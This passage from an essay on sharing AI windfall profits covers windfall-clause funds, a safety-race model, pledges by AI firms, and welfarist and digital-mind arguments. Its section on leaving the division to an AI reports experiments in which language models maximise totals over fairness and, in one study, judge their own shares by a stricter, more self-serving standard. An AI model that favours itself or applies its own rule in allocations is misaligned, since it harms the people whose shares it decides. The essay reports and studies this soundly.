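O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three bodies that could distribute the money. Recipients would have the least say under the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund. Its managers, experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology, would fund whichever projects improved welfare most per dollar. To make corruption harder, the managers would live in different countries, more than one would have to approve each grant, and none could approve a grant that mainly helped their own country. An outside party would also have a contractual right to sue managers who misused the money. These safeguards would not let recipients choose what to fund, so a villager who preferred a road could still receive a clinic.

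The Windfall Trust would instead make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. If it paid cash, people could choose what to buy, but the trustees would still decide how much to pay out and how much to invest. The payments might be small. If 10 billion people shared the $488 billion, each would get about $49 a year. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a later version that would pay the poorest people first and gradually raise the minimum income. The same money would give the poorest billion people $488 each a year.

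Under the AI for Good Fund, separate teams would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals in areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure. An oversight body would decide how much each team received. Its members could include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives, so the public would have some influence over broad priorities, but individual recipients would still get whatever the teams chose to build. The fund also suits AI firms because it advertises their technology and could let them donate computing power or software instead of money. O'Keefe and colleagues would allow such gifts only if a team had asked for them.

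The choice between these bodies matters to Ana and Ben. Suppose a firm owns all 100 units from the earlier examples and owes a tenth of each kind, or 1 near unit and 9 far ones. If a fund gives Ana and Ben identical piles, Ana's satisfaction is about 0.71 and Ben's is 5. If it gives them equal budgets to bid with, Ana buys the near unit, Ben buys the far ones, and their satisfaction rises to 1 and 9. An expert who thought far units did the most good might spend everything on them and leave Ana with nothing.

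Cara gets nothing from any of these bodies. Under the illustrative rates, a firm always owes less than half its profits, so the clause could not provide the 80 units her project needs.

### Cash or services?

Cash suits people who want different things because each can spend it differently. Services work well for everyone only if the organisers know what people want, and two randomised trials suggest that organisers often don't.

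A food programme in Mexico gave some poor villages boxes of ten foods and gave others cash. The economist Jesse Cunha found in 2014 that total food consumption was about the same either way. The boxes changed which foods people ate, because they included some that families would otherwise have bought less of, but they did not meaningfully improve health compared with cash. In Rwanda, the economists Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin compared job training for poor young people with cash grants that cost the same. Both helped, but cash did more for income, consumption and wealth, and training did better only at teaching people about business.

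These trials are good evidence for choosing cash over things people could buy for themselves, but much weaker evidence for choosing it over health programmes. O'Keefe and colleagues cite estimates by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that preventing malaria and treating intestinal worms do more good per dollar than giving cash. Such estimates depend partly on how the evaluator weighs a child's life against a family's income, and the recipients might weigh them differently.

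Cash also works badly for goods that people can only enjoy together. Suppose it would cost $20,000 to drain a mosquito-filled swamp beside a village of 1,000 people, and each villager would pay $50 to be rid of it. If a fund hands out the $20,000 as cash, each villager gets $20, which is too little to drain the swamp alone. Unless the villagers organise a collection, they each end up with $20 instead of something worth $50 to them.

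O'Keefe and colleagues are enthusiastic about Liberal Radicalism, a scheme in which a fund adds to people's contributions to shared projects. It adds most to projects with many contributors, so the villagers would get the swamp drained if enough of them put in a little money. This keeps the choice with recipients, which seems a better default than leaving shared goods to experts. Experts would still have to help with diseases whose causes the recipients don't know.

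### Would rival firms sign?

An AI firm may refuse to sign a windfall clause if the donations would go to causes it dislikes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this with a model of a race to build transformative AI. In the model, a firm moves faster if it puts less effort into safety. The winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the chance that the world avoids a disaster.

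Every firm values a disaster at 0 and its own safe victory at 1. The value it places on a rival's safe victory depends on a parameter called enmity. If enmity is 0.5, that value is 0.5.

Suppose two firms know each other's abilities, and one has a lead of 0.25 on the same scale as safety. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.5. To catch up, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.25, and winning at that level would be worth 0.25 to it. Losing is also worth 0.25 to the rival, because the leader has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, and the rival values that outcome at 0.5. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would gain by reducing its safety enough to overtake. The race therefore has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, although both firms would hate that result.

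Now suppose both firms agree that the winner will donate part of the prize. Bova and colleagues use the term donation enmity for how much the firms dislike the causes that receive the money. If donation enmity is 0.4, giving away the whole prize is worth 0.6 to a firm, whichever firm wins. The donated part gives winner and loser the same benefit, so a larger pledge leaves less to race for. In this example, the results for the leader are:

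| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 53% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 62.5% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Everything | 100% | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging 62.5%, the smallest share that removes the danger completely. The windfall clause's illustrative rates are much lower. A pledge of about 10%, as in the $5 trillion example, would barely slow this race.

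Firms might also sign before anyone knows who will be ahead, but they must then pledge the whole prize to guarantee safety. In the model's standard case, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, each firm can expect about 0.58 from the race without a clause. Each will therefore sign if the donations are worth at least 0.58 to it, which requires a donation enmity of no more than about 0.4. A race between five firms is more dangerous, so the limit rises to about 0.67, and firms would accept causes they liked less than a rival's victory.

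The choice of causes can decide whether firms agree at all, and a cause they all like fairly well can work better than an even split between their favourites. Suppose one firm favours research on ageing and the other favours wildlife, and each values a donation to its own cause at 1 and a donation to the other's at 0. If the money is split evenly, the donations are worth 0.5 to each firm, which is less than the 0.58 each needs to sign, so neither does. If both value malaria prevention at 0.7, they will sign a clause that pays for that.

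The model makes agreement look easier than it is. The clause takes effect only if every rival signs. This stops firms from benefiting from a safer race without pledging their own profits, but lets any one firm block the deal. The firms must also agree about the danger. A leading firm that believes its AI is already safe expects signing to lose it money and bring no benefit, and that firm may be the most dangerous one.

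If only some firms sign, investors may move their money to firms that don't. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could donate shares instead of cash and sell new investors a class of shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. This would reassure investors at the expense of the donation recipients, who would be paid after them.

### Could anyone enforce the promise?

A firm with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would try hard to avoid paying. Some of the obvious ways are easy to block. The contract can include subsidiaries' profits, so moving money between them doesn't reduce what the firm owes. The firm can pay dividends only from what remains after allowing for its debts, including any under the clause. Selling the AI to a firm that hasn't signed doesn't avoid the obligation either, because the sale price counts as profit.

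Open defiance is more worrying. A firm that earned more than 1% of gross world product could hire the best lawyers, use its own AI to find loopholes, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving the distributors access to any AI that would help the firm in court and making the firm pay the distributors' legal fees, but these measures only help if the firm still obeys judges.

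On the other hand, a government that can make such a firm obey a judge can also tax it or break it up. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* gives two examples. The American government broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue peaked in the 1970s at about 0.4% of gross world product. The Crown eventually nationalised the British East India Company, even though it had its own armies. The clause may therefore be enforceable only where governments are strong enough not to need it.

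The best argument for the clause over taxation is that strong governments mostly spend tax revenue on their own citizens. An American tax on an American firm would probably do nothing for a girl in Azerbaijan who bears the risk of AI without having heard of it, whereas a contract could direct money to her. The clause is most useful when courts still work but voters won't pay for large transfers abroad, which describes the present quite well. O'Keefe and colleagues don't offer it as a substitute for taxation and would let a fair global tax replace it.

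### Spreading capital before the windfall

Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI object that the clause takes effect too late. By the time large payments fall due, they argue, a few people will already own most of the economy, and everyone else will depend on them to keep a promise. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, they call for predistribution, which means giving people capital, skills and access to technology before the inequality arises.

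They cite the American GI Bill of 1944, which gave veterans education, housing and business loans that many used to build lasting wealth. For AI, they suggest measures such as a public allocation of computing power for every citizen, cheaper access in poor countries, and shares in self-driving truck companies for drivers who lose their jobs. A basic income would also count as predistribution if it started early enough for people to invest the money.

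An earlier criticism, in *Predistribution over Redistribution*, understates how much the clause would raise. The paper says a firm that earns 10% of gross world product would donate about 1.81% of its profits, but the firm would donate 1.81% of gross world product, which is about 18% of its profits. This is still a modest share for such a powerful firm, which would keep the other 82% along with control of its technology.

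Huang and Manning are right about timing, but their case is much stronger for capital than for skills. If AI eventually does nearly all work better than people can, a course in using it will lose most of its value, while a share in the company that owns it will not. They reply that people could still own AI assets and direct AI systems towards their own aims when nobody needs a job. That is a good argument for ownership and also supports free access to AI, but it does little to justify training people for work.

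People also differ in how much they want what predistribution offers. Someone who wants to start a business can use an allocation of computing power, while someone who wants a quiet life would prefer to sell it. Letting people sell their allocations suits both, although widespread selling could concentrate ownership again.

The two policies are compatible. Predistribution costs money now, whether or not AI later produces extreme profits, while a windfall clause costs a firm little unless it becomes extraordinarily rich. A government that can afford only modest grants of capital today would still want a claim on extreme profits later.

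### Cutting prices instead

A firm that wants to benefit humanity could also avoid making windfall profits in the first place. In *Distributing the Windfall from Transformative Technologies*, Schnidman and Korinek find that an AI developer can do more for social welfare by lowering its prices than by extracting large profits.

A firm can create less total benefit by donating its profit than by charging a lower price. Suppose an AI service costs $20 a month to run for each customer. There are 100 possible customers, and the most that each would pay ranges evenly from nothing to $100. To make the largest profit, the firm charges $60, sells to 40 people and earns $1,600. These customers gain another $800 between them, because most would have paid more than $60. If the firm donates all its profit, the total benefit is $2,400. If it charges only $20, it sells to 80 people, who gain $3,200 between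 them. The extra $800 goes to the 40 new customers, who value the service at more than the $20 it costs to run but would not pay $60.

This comparison leaves out the cost of research. At $20, the firm has nothing left to pay for developing the next model. The comparison also measures benefit by what people would pay, which gives more weight to the wishes of the rich. Schnidman and Korinek partly address the second problem by proposing that firms charge less in poor countries.

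Lehr and Restrepo (2025) similarly conclude in *Price of Intelligence* that a socially minded firm with a lot of market power should usually set prices closer to the cost of providing the service. A possible exception is the very short run, when cheap AI might put people out of work faster than they can adjust. They also oppose taxing AI to protect jobs, because firms with market power already charge too much for it.

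Low prices help people in proportion to how much AI they want to use. A novelist who dislikes AI gains only indirectly, as other goods become cheaper, and a farmer without electricity may gain nothing for years. A cash payment would help both immediately. Price cuts waste less than donated profits, but they spread the benefits less evenly among people with different tastes. A reasonable mixture might be for a firm to charge somewhat more than its costs, recover its research spending, and owe part of any remaining profit to people who may never become its customers.

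Schnidman and Korinek also find that a developer can raise growth and welfare by using its AI for research and investment before consumption. Because the rewards come later, a 25-year-old would probably welcome this, while a 90-year-old has good reason to prefer the money now.

### What AI firms have pledged

No major AI company had adopted a windfall clause by the start of 2025. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, resolved as "No". None appears to have signed one since.

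OpenAI came closest to such a pledge in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Profits above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. For very large windfalls this was more generous than the clause, because nearly all the additional profit would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI abandoned the cap in 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit received roughly a quarter of the company instead.

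That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, promised in March 2026 to give away $1 billion over the following year, according to Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026). OpenAI has also talked with White House officials for more than a year about the proposed public fund for donated AI shares, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has an AI division, has promised one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" in 2027, The National reports in *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

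Anthropic made the largest new pledge in October 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public. It committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At a valuation of $1 trillion, those shares would be worth $50 billion. According to Pollard and Grantham-Philips, Anthropic said the fund might support nonprofits or give money to "specific populations", but had not decided who would benefit or how it would govern the fund. The fund is to be a limited liability company, which can pay individuals directly. It can also disclose less than a charitable foundation and doesn't have to spend a minimum amount each year.

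A 5% stake would pay more than the windfall clause in most plausible futures. Ignoring tax and assuming the firm distributed all its profits to shareholders, the stake would pay more until annual profits reached about $1.5 trillion in today's economy. With profits of $1 trillion, the stake would pay $50 billion and the clause $8.8 billion. At $5 trillion, the stake would pay $250 billion and the clause $771 billion.

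## Dividing by benefit, and guaranteeing a minimum for modest wants

Anthropic has not decided who will benefit from its planned fund. Many charities would spend the money where it does the most good, and a welfarist would distribute all the gains from AI the same way. Suppose equal shares would give $1,000 each to a billionaire who will never notice it and a patient who needs $2,000 for an operation. If resources matter only because of what they do for people, both payments should go to the patient.

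Among people who are alike, this reasoning still supports equal shares. If two people have the same needs and each extra dollar does less for them than the last, moving a dollar from the richer to the poorer does more good than harm until they have the same amount. Utilitarians have long defended redistribution this way. The argument no longer supports equal shares when people gain different amounts from the same resources.

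### The largest total or equal satisfaction

Suppose Lena and Tom share 100 units. Lena's satisfaction is the square root of the number of units she gets. Tom has an illness that halves the satisfaction he gets from any number of units, like the disability in the insurance example. He therefore needs four times as many units as Lena to be equally satisfied.

| Aim | Lena's units | Tom's units | Lena's satisfaction | Tom's satisfaction | Total |
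|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 2.24 | 11.18 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 3.54 | 10.61 |
| Equal satisfaction | 20 | 80 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 8.94 |

When Lena and Tom have equal shares, one more unit would benefit her twice as much as him. Moving units from Tom to Lena therefore raises their total satisfaction until she has four times as many as he does. A planner who wants them to be equally satisfied would instead move units from Lena to Tom, which leaves the total a fifth below its maximum.

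Maximising the total takes resources away from Tom because he is ill, which seems cruel. Equalising satisfaction treats him better, but it would treat a healthy man with an expensive taste the same way. Prioritarians take a middle position by adding up benefits but giving more weight to those that go to people who are worse off. If the planner adds up the square roots of the two satisfaction levels, Tom gets only about 39 units, which is still less than an equal share.

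Any rule that adds up satisfaction also depends on how the planner scores satisfaction. With the original scores for Ana and Ben, the total is largest when Ana gets a quarter of one near unit and Ben gets everything else. If each person's scores run from 0 to 1 instead, the total is largest when Ana gets all 10 near units, even though nothing about Ana or Ben has changed.

Multiplying people's scores avoids this problem, because rescaling a person's scores doesn't change which division has the largest product. This rule gives Lena and Tom 50 units each, Ana all the near units, and Cara the 80 units her project needs, leaving 20 for Ben. Its weakness is that a single zero makes the whole product zero, so if Cara needed 99 units, the rule would give her 99 and leave Ben with 1.

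### Minds that gain more from everything

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than other people lose. Maximizing total welfare would then require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that AI could make such beings real. They call these beings super-beneficiaries and describe nine ways a digital mind might get more welfare than a human from the same resources.

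First, software is quick to copy, so digital minds could soon outnumber people. Second, they could live on fewer resources, without houses or food. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Third, a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human, which would fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

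Digital minds might also enjoy life more than humans do. Boredom and habit wear down human pleasures, and a designer could leave both out of a digital mind. Evolution favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal matters as much. A designer may therefore be able to create stronger pleasures than ours, perhaps as intense as the worst pains.

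The other four ways depend more on what welfare is. If welfare is getting what one wants, a designer could make a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist. Digital minds might want things more strongly than people do, though there is no agreed way to compare the strength of wants. They might also know more and have deeper friendships. Finally, many tiny minds or a few giant ones might produce welfare more efficiently than human-sized ones, since it would be a coincidence if human size were the most efficient.

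The best case for giving digital minds a larger share is that they could need few resources to live and could think quickly, since these traits would matter on almost any view that counts digital lives at all. The example of a mind that is happy about fourteen stars seems to be a better reason to reject equating welfare with satisfied wants than to give that mind a galaxy.

If super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian has to give them everything and let humanity die out once people are no longer useful. Most people reject this, but more familiar principles also lead to problems. Suppose a state has $1 million a year for a basic income. A human needs $10,000 a year to survive, so the money can support 100 humans. If 9,900 digital minds that need only $100 a year each also qualify, an equal split gives everyone $100, which is enough to keep all the digital minds alive but none of the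 humans. Paying by benefit also favors the digital minds, since $100 buys one of them a year of life and buys a human less than four days.

Other welfarist theories don't protect people either. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much welfare. Replacing the human raises both total and average welfare. Prioritarians also favor the replacement. If they add up the square roots of welfare, for example, a human with a welfare of 1 counts for 1, and the ten digital minds count for 10 each, or 100 altogether. By these theories, each further replacement is also an improvement, until no humans are left.

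Hong proposes adding up the welfare of each group and then giving less weight to further gains by the group that is better off. The best division depends on how fast the weight falls. Humans get about 0.1% of resources with a square root and half with a logarithm. Hong supports the idea with cases such as a choice between a reserve that saves the last polar bears and a shopping mall that would produce more total welfare, where many people would choose the reserve.

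Someone has to decide what counts as a group. Under the logarithmic version, every group gets an equal share, so if digital minds counted as nine groups, humans would get a tenth instead of half. Hong also starts from the judgement that replacing humanity is wrong and looks for a welfarist theory that implies this. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a theory that allows a human share anywhere from 0.1% to 50% gives little help with deciding the division.

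Shulman and Bostrom's compromise is more practical. It would give super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this split 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, and for ordinary people it might be at least 90% as good as keeping everything. On the lower estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> reachable stars, each person would get more than 12,000 stars. The compromise would suit Ana very well, but anyone with Ben's linear preference would see it as losing nearly everything.

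The agreement would also be hard to maintain once humans were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that mostly want to uphold it. They point out that societies already spend money to protect minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. But they ask whether it is acceptable to design minds to consent. That consent probably isn't enough to justify the design, because a designer could obtain it for almost any arrangement, including slavery.

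### A minimum that costs almost nothing

Bostrom and colleagues make a more modest proposal, which doesn't require finding the best use of every resource. Some wants can be fully satisfied, have at least a little support, and lose out to other wants only because resources are scarce. A society rich enough to satisfy such wants with a tiny fraction of its resources should do so. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It could cover a basic income for everyone, help for wild animals, and artistic or sentimental projects that few people care about.

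They argue that in a very rich world, how generous the powerful are matters less than whether they are generous at all, because even a little generosity can achieve a lot. Foreign aid worth 0.1% of a poor country's output changes little, but the same share of an extremely rich country's output might provide an excellent life for everybody on Earth. Raising the share to 10% might add much less than the first 0.1% did. The same applies to individual values. A planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and very slightly about animals will allow factory farming while the economy is small, but will discourage it once the cost becomes trivial. Only a planner who doesn't care about animals at all will never discourage it.

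Their main example is the income of $40,000 a year for everyone from 5% of world output. The arithmetic behind it is as follows:

1. There were about 7.6 billion people, so the payments would cost $304 trillion a year.
2. If $304 trillion is 5% of output, total output must be about $6.1 quadrillion.
3. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries. The economy would have to grow to about 75 times the first figure or 48 times the second, and six doublings would multiply it by 64.

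The arithmetic is right, but the 5% covers only the cash. Bostrom and colleagues also mention futuristic health care and entertainment, which would have to be very cheap or come out of the other 95%. For 5% to cover the cash for 8 billion people, the economy would need to grow about 53-fold from today's output of about $120 trillion. That would take about 200 years at the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. It would take about six years if advanced AI made the economy double every year, as the economist Robin Hanson thinks possible.

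A guaranteed minimum works very well for Ana, who reaches half her maximum satisfaction with 2.5 near units and 90% of it with 8.1. But near units are scarce. If a hundred people shared her tastes, there would be only a tenth of a unit for each, so a want that takes few resources to satisfy for one person can be impossible to satisfy for everyone who has it.

Cara gets nothing from the minimum because her want, though satiable, takes 80% of everything to satisfy. Ben's want isn't satiable at all. The proposal also leaves out wants that other people oppose for reasons besides the resources they use, which could exclude quite a lot. For example, a dictator may oppose a basic income because poor people are easier to control.

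Still, this is the most convincing part of the case for dividing by benefit. It depends only on Ana being able to get nearly all she wants while Ben gives up little, so nobody has to measure whether she gains more than he does. It doesn't settle who should receive the remaining 95%.

### Ordinary wants nearby, unusual ones far away

*Stratified Utopia* (2025) proposes using the resources near Earth to satisfy everyday wants and giving the distant galaxies to people with linear preferences. The essay describes the universe as a series of shells. In the innermost shell, people still drive to work and go to parties, but extreme poverty and factory farming no longer exist. Further out, people live for centuries or have mechanical bodies. Simulated worlds lie further still, and beyond them is matter arranged purely to produce as much welfare as possible.

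This division is appealing because each side might get about 99% of what it wants. Ana and Ben do almost as well, because they end up with the same division as in the equal-income market. Ana gets everything she wants, and Ben gets 90% of his maximum. Welfarists and resourcists can therefore agree on how to divide resources among people who want different things, while disagreeing about why the result is fair.

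The essay favors dividing the universe by place rather than by time, because a boundary in space doesn't expire. If the whole universe went to ordinary wants for the first million years and to unusual ones afterwards, someone would eventually come to Earth to convert everyone's descendants into something more efficient.

The essay argues that a split can be fair even if one group gets 99% of the stars, because the number of stars is a poor measure of what a share is worth. This seems right as long as the people near Earth don't want the rest. But that could change if some of them told an AI to make them as rich as possible, or started to care about minds in distant galaxies. The essay gives its proposal only about a 5% chance of coming true, partly for this reason.

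A more serious problem is that some values oppose each other. Someone who thinks that wild nature consists mostly of suffering may want to abolish it everywhere, including on Earth, while someone else would be heartbroken to lose it. Two religions may want different buildings on the same hill. And if Ana is horrified by what Ben does to the minds he creates, moving him a billion light years away doesn't help, because she is horrified that it happens at all. The proposal suits people who want different things and don't much mind what others do. Conflicts between opposed values would be left to bargaining, if anything can settle them.

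### Leaving the division to an AI system

An AI system might be able to learn what billions of people want, which no official could. It could ask people to describe their wants in their own words, estimate what each would gain, and work out a division. It would also need a rule for dividing, and if its instructions said only to be fair, it would have to choose that rule itself. Several groups of researchers have tested which rule language models use.

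Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, gave three models lists of how much each person valued each item and asked for a fair division. A typical case had 5 people and 15 items. When items can't be split, it is often impossible to prevent all envy, so the study also used a weaker test, which requires that nobody envy another person's bundle once one item is removed from it. A score of 35% on this test means that someone valued their own bundle only 35% as much as what remained of another person's.

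| Method | Average share of the largest possible total | Average score on the weaker envy test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Largest product of scores | 86% | 100% |

The models came close to the largest total but left a lot of envy. Choosing the division with the largest product gave up a little of the total and removed the envy that the test measures. Some people in these cases had higher values for everything, and the models did worse on the envy test the more people's totals differed. They were treating people with large numbers as small-scale super-beneficiaries, although we can't tell from the numbers alone who would gain more.

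Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, compared models with people. One of their cases has three people, three items and 5 units of money:

| Person | Value of item 1 | Value of item 2 | Value of item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose each person gets the item with their own number. If the second person also gets the money, everyone has a satisfaction of 45, but the third person envies the first. If the third gets it instead, nobody envies anyone, but satisfaction is unequal. The largest total satisfaction requires giving the third person both item 1 and item 3, which leaves the first with at most the 5 units of money. Among human subjects, 55.1% chose equal satisfaction. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 never did.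 In another case, without money, 32.6% of people chose the equal split, GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

This doesn't prove that the models gave equality less weight. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of ready-made divisions, GPT-4o picked the most equal one more than 60% of the time in every case, and Claude usually picked it too. Gemini and Llama hardly ever did. When the models had to construct a division themselves, they often gave each item in turn to whoever valued it most, a shortcut that tends to produce a high total value.

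A longer experiment found a similar pattern. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign a series of tasks to 12 weaker AI systems, and treated each task as a job opportunity. On a scale where 1 means that everyone gets the same number of tasks, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while random assignment scored 0.82. Giving each task to the system that had received the fewest so far scored 0.96, and also beat all 20 models on a combined measure of equality and output. Because the recipients were programs that gained nothing from a task, the experiment is better evidence of how models trade equality against output than of how their choices would affect human welfare.

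By contrast, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 medical dilemmas, and all of them tended to put justice above the patient's benefit. The models mostly treated justice as equal distribution rather than help for those in greatest need. They favoured justice when a committee was deciding, but gave more weight to the patient's benefit or wishes when a doctor or the patient was.

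In Lukk (2026), *FairFund-Bench*, 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for help. They nearly always split the money equally if the requests differed only in the person's name. When the requests also differed in other ways, average gaps between racial groups grew from $36 to $121. The cause of the hardship mattered far more than race. People who lost a job because of weak sales got more than people who lost one through drinking, much as Cohen would help Paul but not Louis. Human donors make similar judgements, so the models may have copied a common opinion about who deserves help rather than applied a theory.

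A model can also apply a different standard when the share is its own. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates dividing ten items and asked whether it accepted its bundle. The more advanced models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Terra, accepted nearly every envy-free division and almost none that met only a weaker standard of fairness, while people accepted the weaker ones about half the time. When offered a swap that would help both sides, all the models accepted in more than 80% of cases, while people accepted in fewer than half. Some people made swaps that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

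The preference for a large total therefore appears in several experiments, but it isn't a settled principle. Cookson and colleagues and Hosseini and Khanna tested models from 2024, and newer ones may divide goods differently. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded, which should worry anyone who wants to let a model divide the gains. Billions of people could get different shares because an official wrote "acceptable" instead of "fair", or mentioned a committee.

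People don't seem to want a special standard for machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on splitting £10, people found the same split most appropriate whether a human or a language model decided. Someone still has to choose the standard, and it would be better for people to choose it openly than to ask an AI for a fair result. Cookson and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini followed the envy test more reliably when the prompt stated it as a purely mathematical problem and left out the word "fair". Claude still favoured the larger total with that prompt, so people would also need to check that the AI had applied the rule they chose.

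## The objection that equal shares and equal chances are worth different amounts

If people choose the rule for dividing the gains openly, they will disagree about it even if they all believe in equality. Someone who wants a quiet life near home has a reason to vote for equal shares, and someone with a single enormous project has a reason to vote for a lottery. An objection to both rules builds on this disagreement:

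1. Resources and chances matter because of what they are worth to the people who get them.
2. The same share, or the same chance, can be worth a great deal to one claimant and almost nothing to another.
3. A rule that treats claimants as equals must take account of whatever makes their shares matter.
4. Equal shares and equal chances take no account of what they are worth to each claimant.
5. So neither rule, on its own, treats claimants as equals.

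The objection assumes that fairness depends on how much a share is worth to the person who receives it, which welfarists accept and resourcists reject. How much that worth varies between people is partly a factual question that surveys can help answer. But the objection also seems to require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, which Robbins and Arrow thought impossible.

A weaker version of the objection doesn't need the comparison. Each claimant can rank equal shares and equal chances by their own preferences alone, and if their rankings differ, equality doesn't determine which rule to use. This version doesn't show that either rule is unfair, but it is much harder to rebut.

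### Ana and Cara prefer different rules

Suppose Ana and Cara have equal claims to the 10 near units and 90 far ones. They can split each kind equally or hold a lottery in which the winner takes everything.

| Rule | Ana's satisfaction | Cara's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Identical split | √5, about 2.24 | 0 |
| Winner-takes-all lottery | 1.58 on average | 0.5 on average |

Only the lottery gives Cara a chance of finishing her project, but it lowers Ana's satisfaction by almost a third on average. Both rules treat the two women alike, so someone who cares only about equality has no reason to prefer either.

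Adding up their scores doesn't help either, because the answer again depends on the scale. The split has the higher total with the original scores, 2.24 to 2.08, but the lottery has the higher total if each person's scores run from 0 to 1, 1 to 0.71.

An auction with equal budgets would satisfy both completely, since Ana would buy the near units and Cara the far ones. That works only because they want different things. If all 100 units were near Earth, they would be bidding for the same good and would again disagree about whether to split it equally or hold a lottery. Ana would get about 7.07 from an equal split and 5 from the lottery, while Cara would still get 0 from the split and 0.5 from the lottery.

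A claimant prefers an equal split among *n* people to a 1/*n* chance of everything when a 1/*n* share gives them more than 1/*n* of the satisfaction they would get from the whole, with having nothing scored as 0. This is true of people with diminishing returns but not of people with increasing returns. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes an imaginary society of people with increasing returns, who put all their money into a pot and give it to one of them at random.

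The disagreement grows with the number of claimants. With 100 claimants, someone whose satisfaction is the square root of their share values the equal split ten times as much as the lottery, while someone whose satisfaction is the square of their share values the lottery a hundred times as much as the split. With billions of claimants, the wrong rule could give someone almost none of the satisfaction they could expect from the other.

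### Approved steps that leave everyone worse off

Perhaps we could make one clear improvement after another instead of choosing between general rules. Two principles look safe enough for this. The first is to accept every Pareto improvement. The second is to accept any transfer from someone who has more of every good to someone who has less of every good, provided the giver doesn't end up with less of any good than the receiver. The second seems especially useful because we can apply it without knowing what either person likes.

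Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003) proved in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* that the principles contradict each other whenever two people have different preferences. Suppose Alma and Bruno hold land and energy. Alma's satisfaction is her energy plus 10 times her land, and Bruno's is his land plus 10 times his energy.

| Stage | Alma's land and energy | Alma's satisfaction | Bruno's land and energy | Bruno's satisfaction |
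|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 and 5 | 55 | 4 and 4 | 44 |
| Alma gives Bruno some of both | 4.6 and 4.99 | 50.99 | 4.4 and 4.01 | 44.50 |
| Both exchange their bundles for ones they like equally well | 5 and 0.99 | 50.99 | 20 and 2.45 | 44.50 |
| Bruno gives Alma some of both | 5.01 and 1.59 | 51.69 | 19.99 and 1.85 | 38.49 |

Alma begins with more of both goods than Bruno, so her gift to him is an improvement under the transfer principle. The exchange leaves both as satisfied as before, so neither can object to it. (A slightly more generous exchange would make both better off without changing the rest of the example.) Bruno now has more of both goods, so his gift to Alma is also an improvement under the transfer principle. But both are worse off than at the start, so returning there would be a Pareto improvement. Someone who followed both the transfer and Pareto principles could therefore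 repeat these steps forever.

The trouble is that each person gives away something they love and the other hardly wants. Alma gives up mostly land, and Bruno later gives up mostly energy. Each gift makes the bundles look more equal, but the giver loses far more than they would have with a well-chosen gift.

A fair objection to the exchange is that it changes the total from 9 units of each good to 25 of land and 3.44 of energy. Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that the principles don't conflict if only two people share a fixed stock. If Alma has more than half of everything, no exchange that she accepts can leave her with less than half of everything, so the gifts never change direction.

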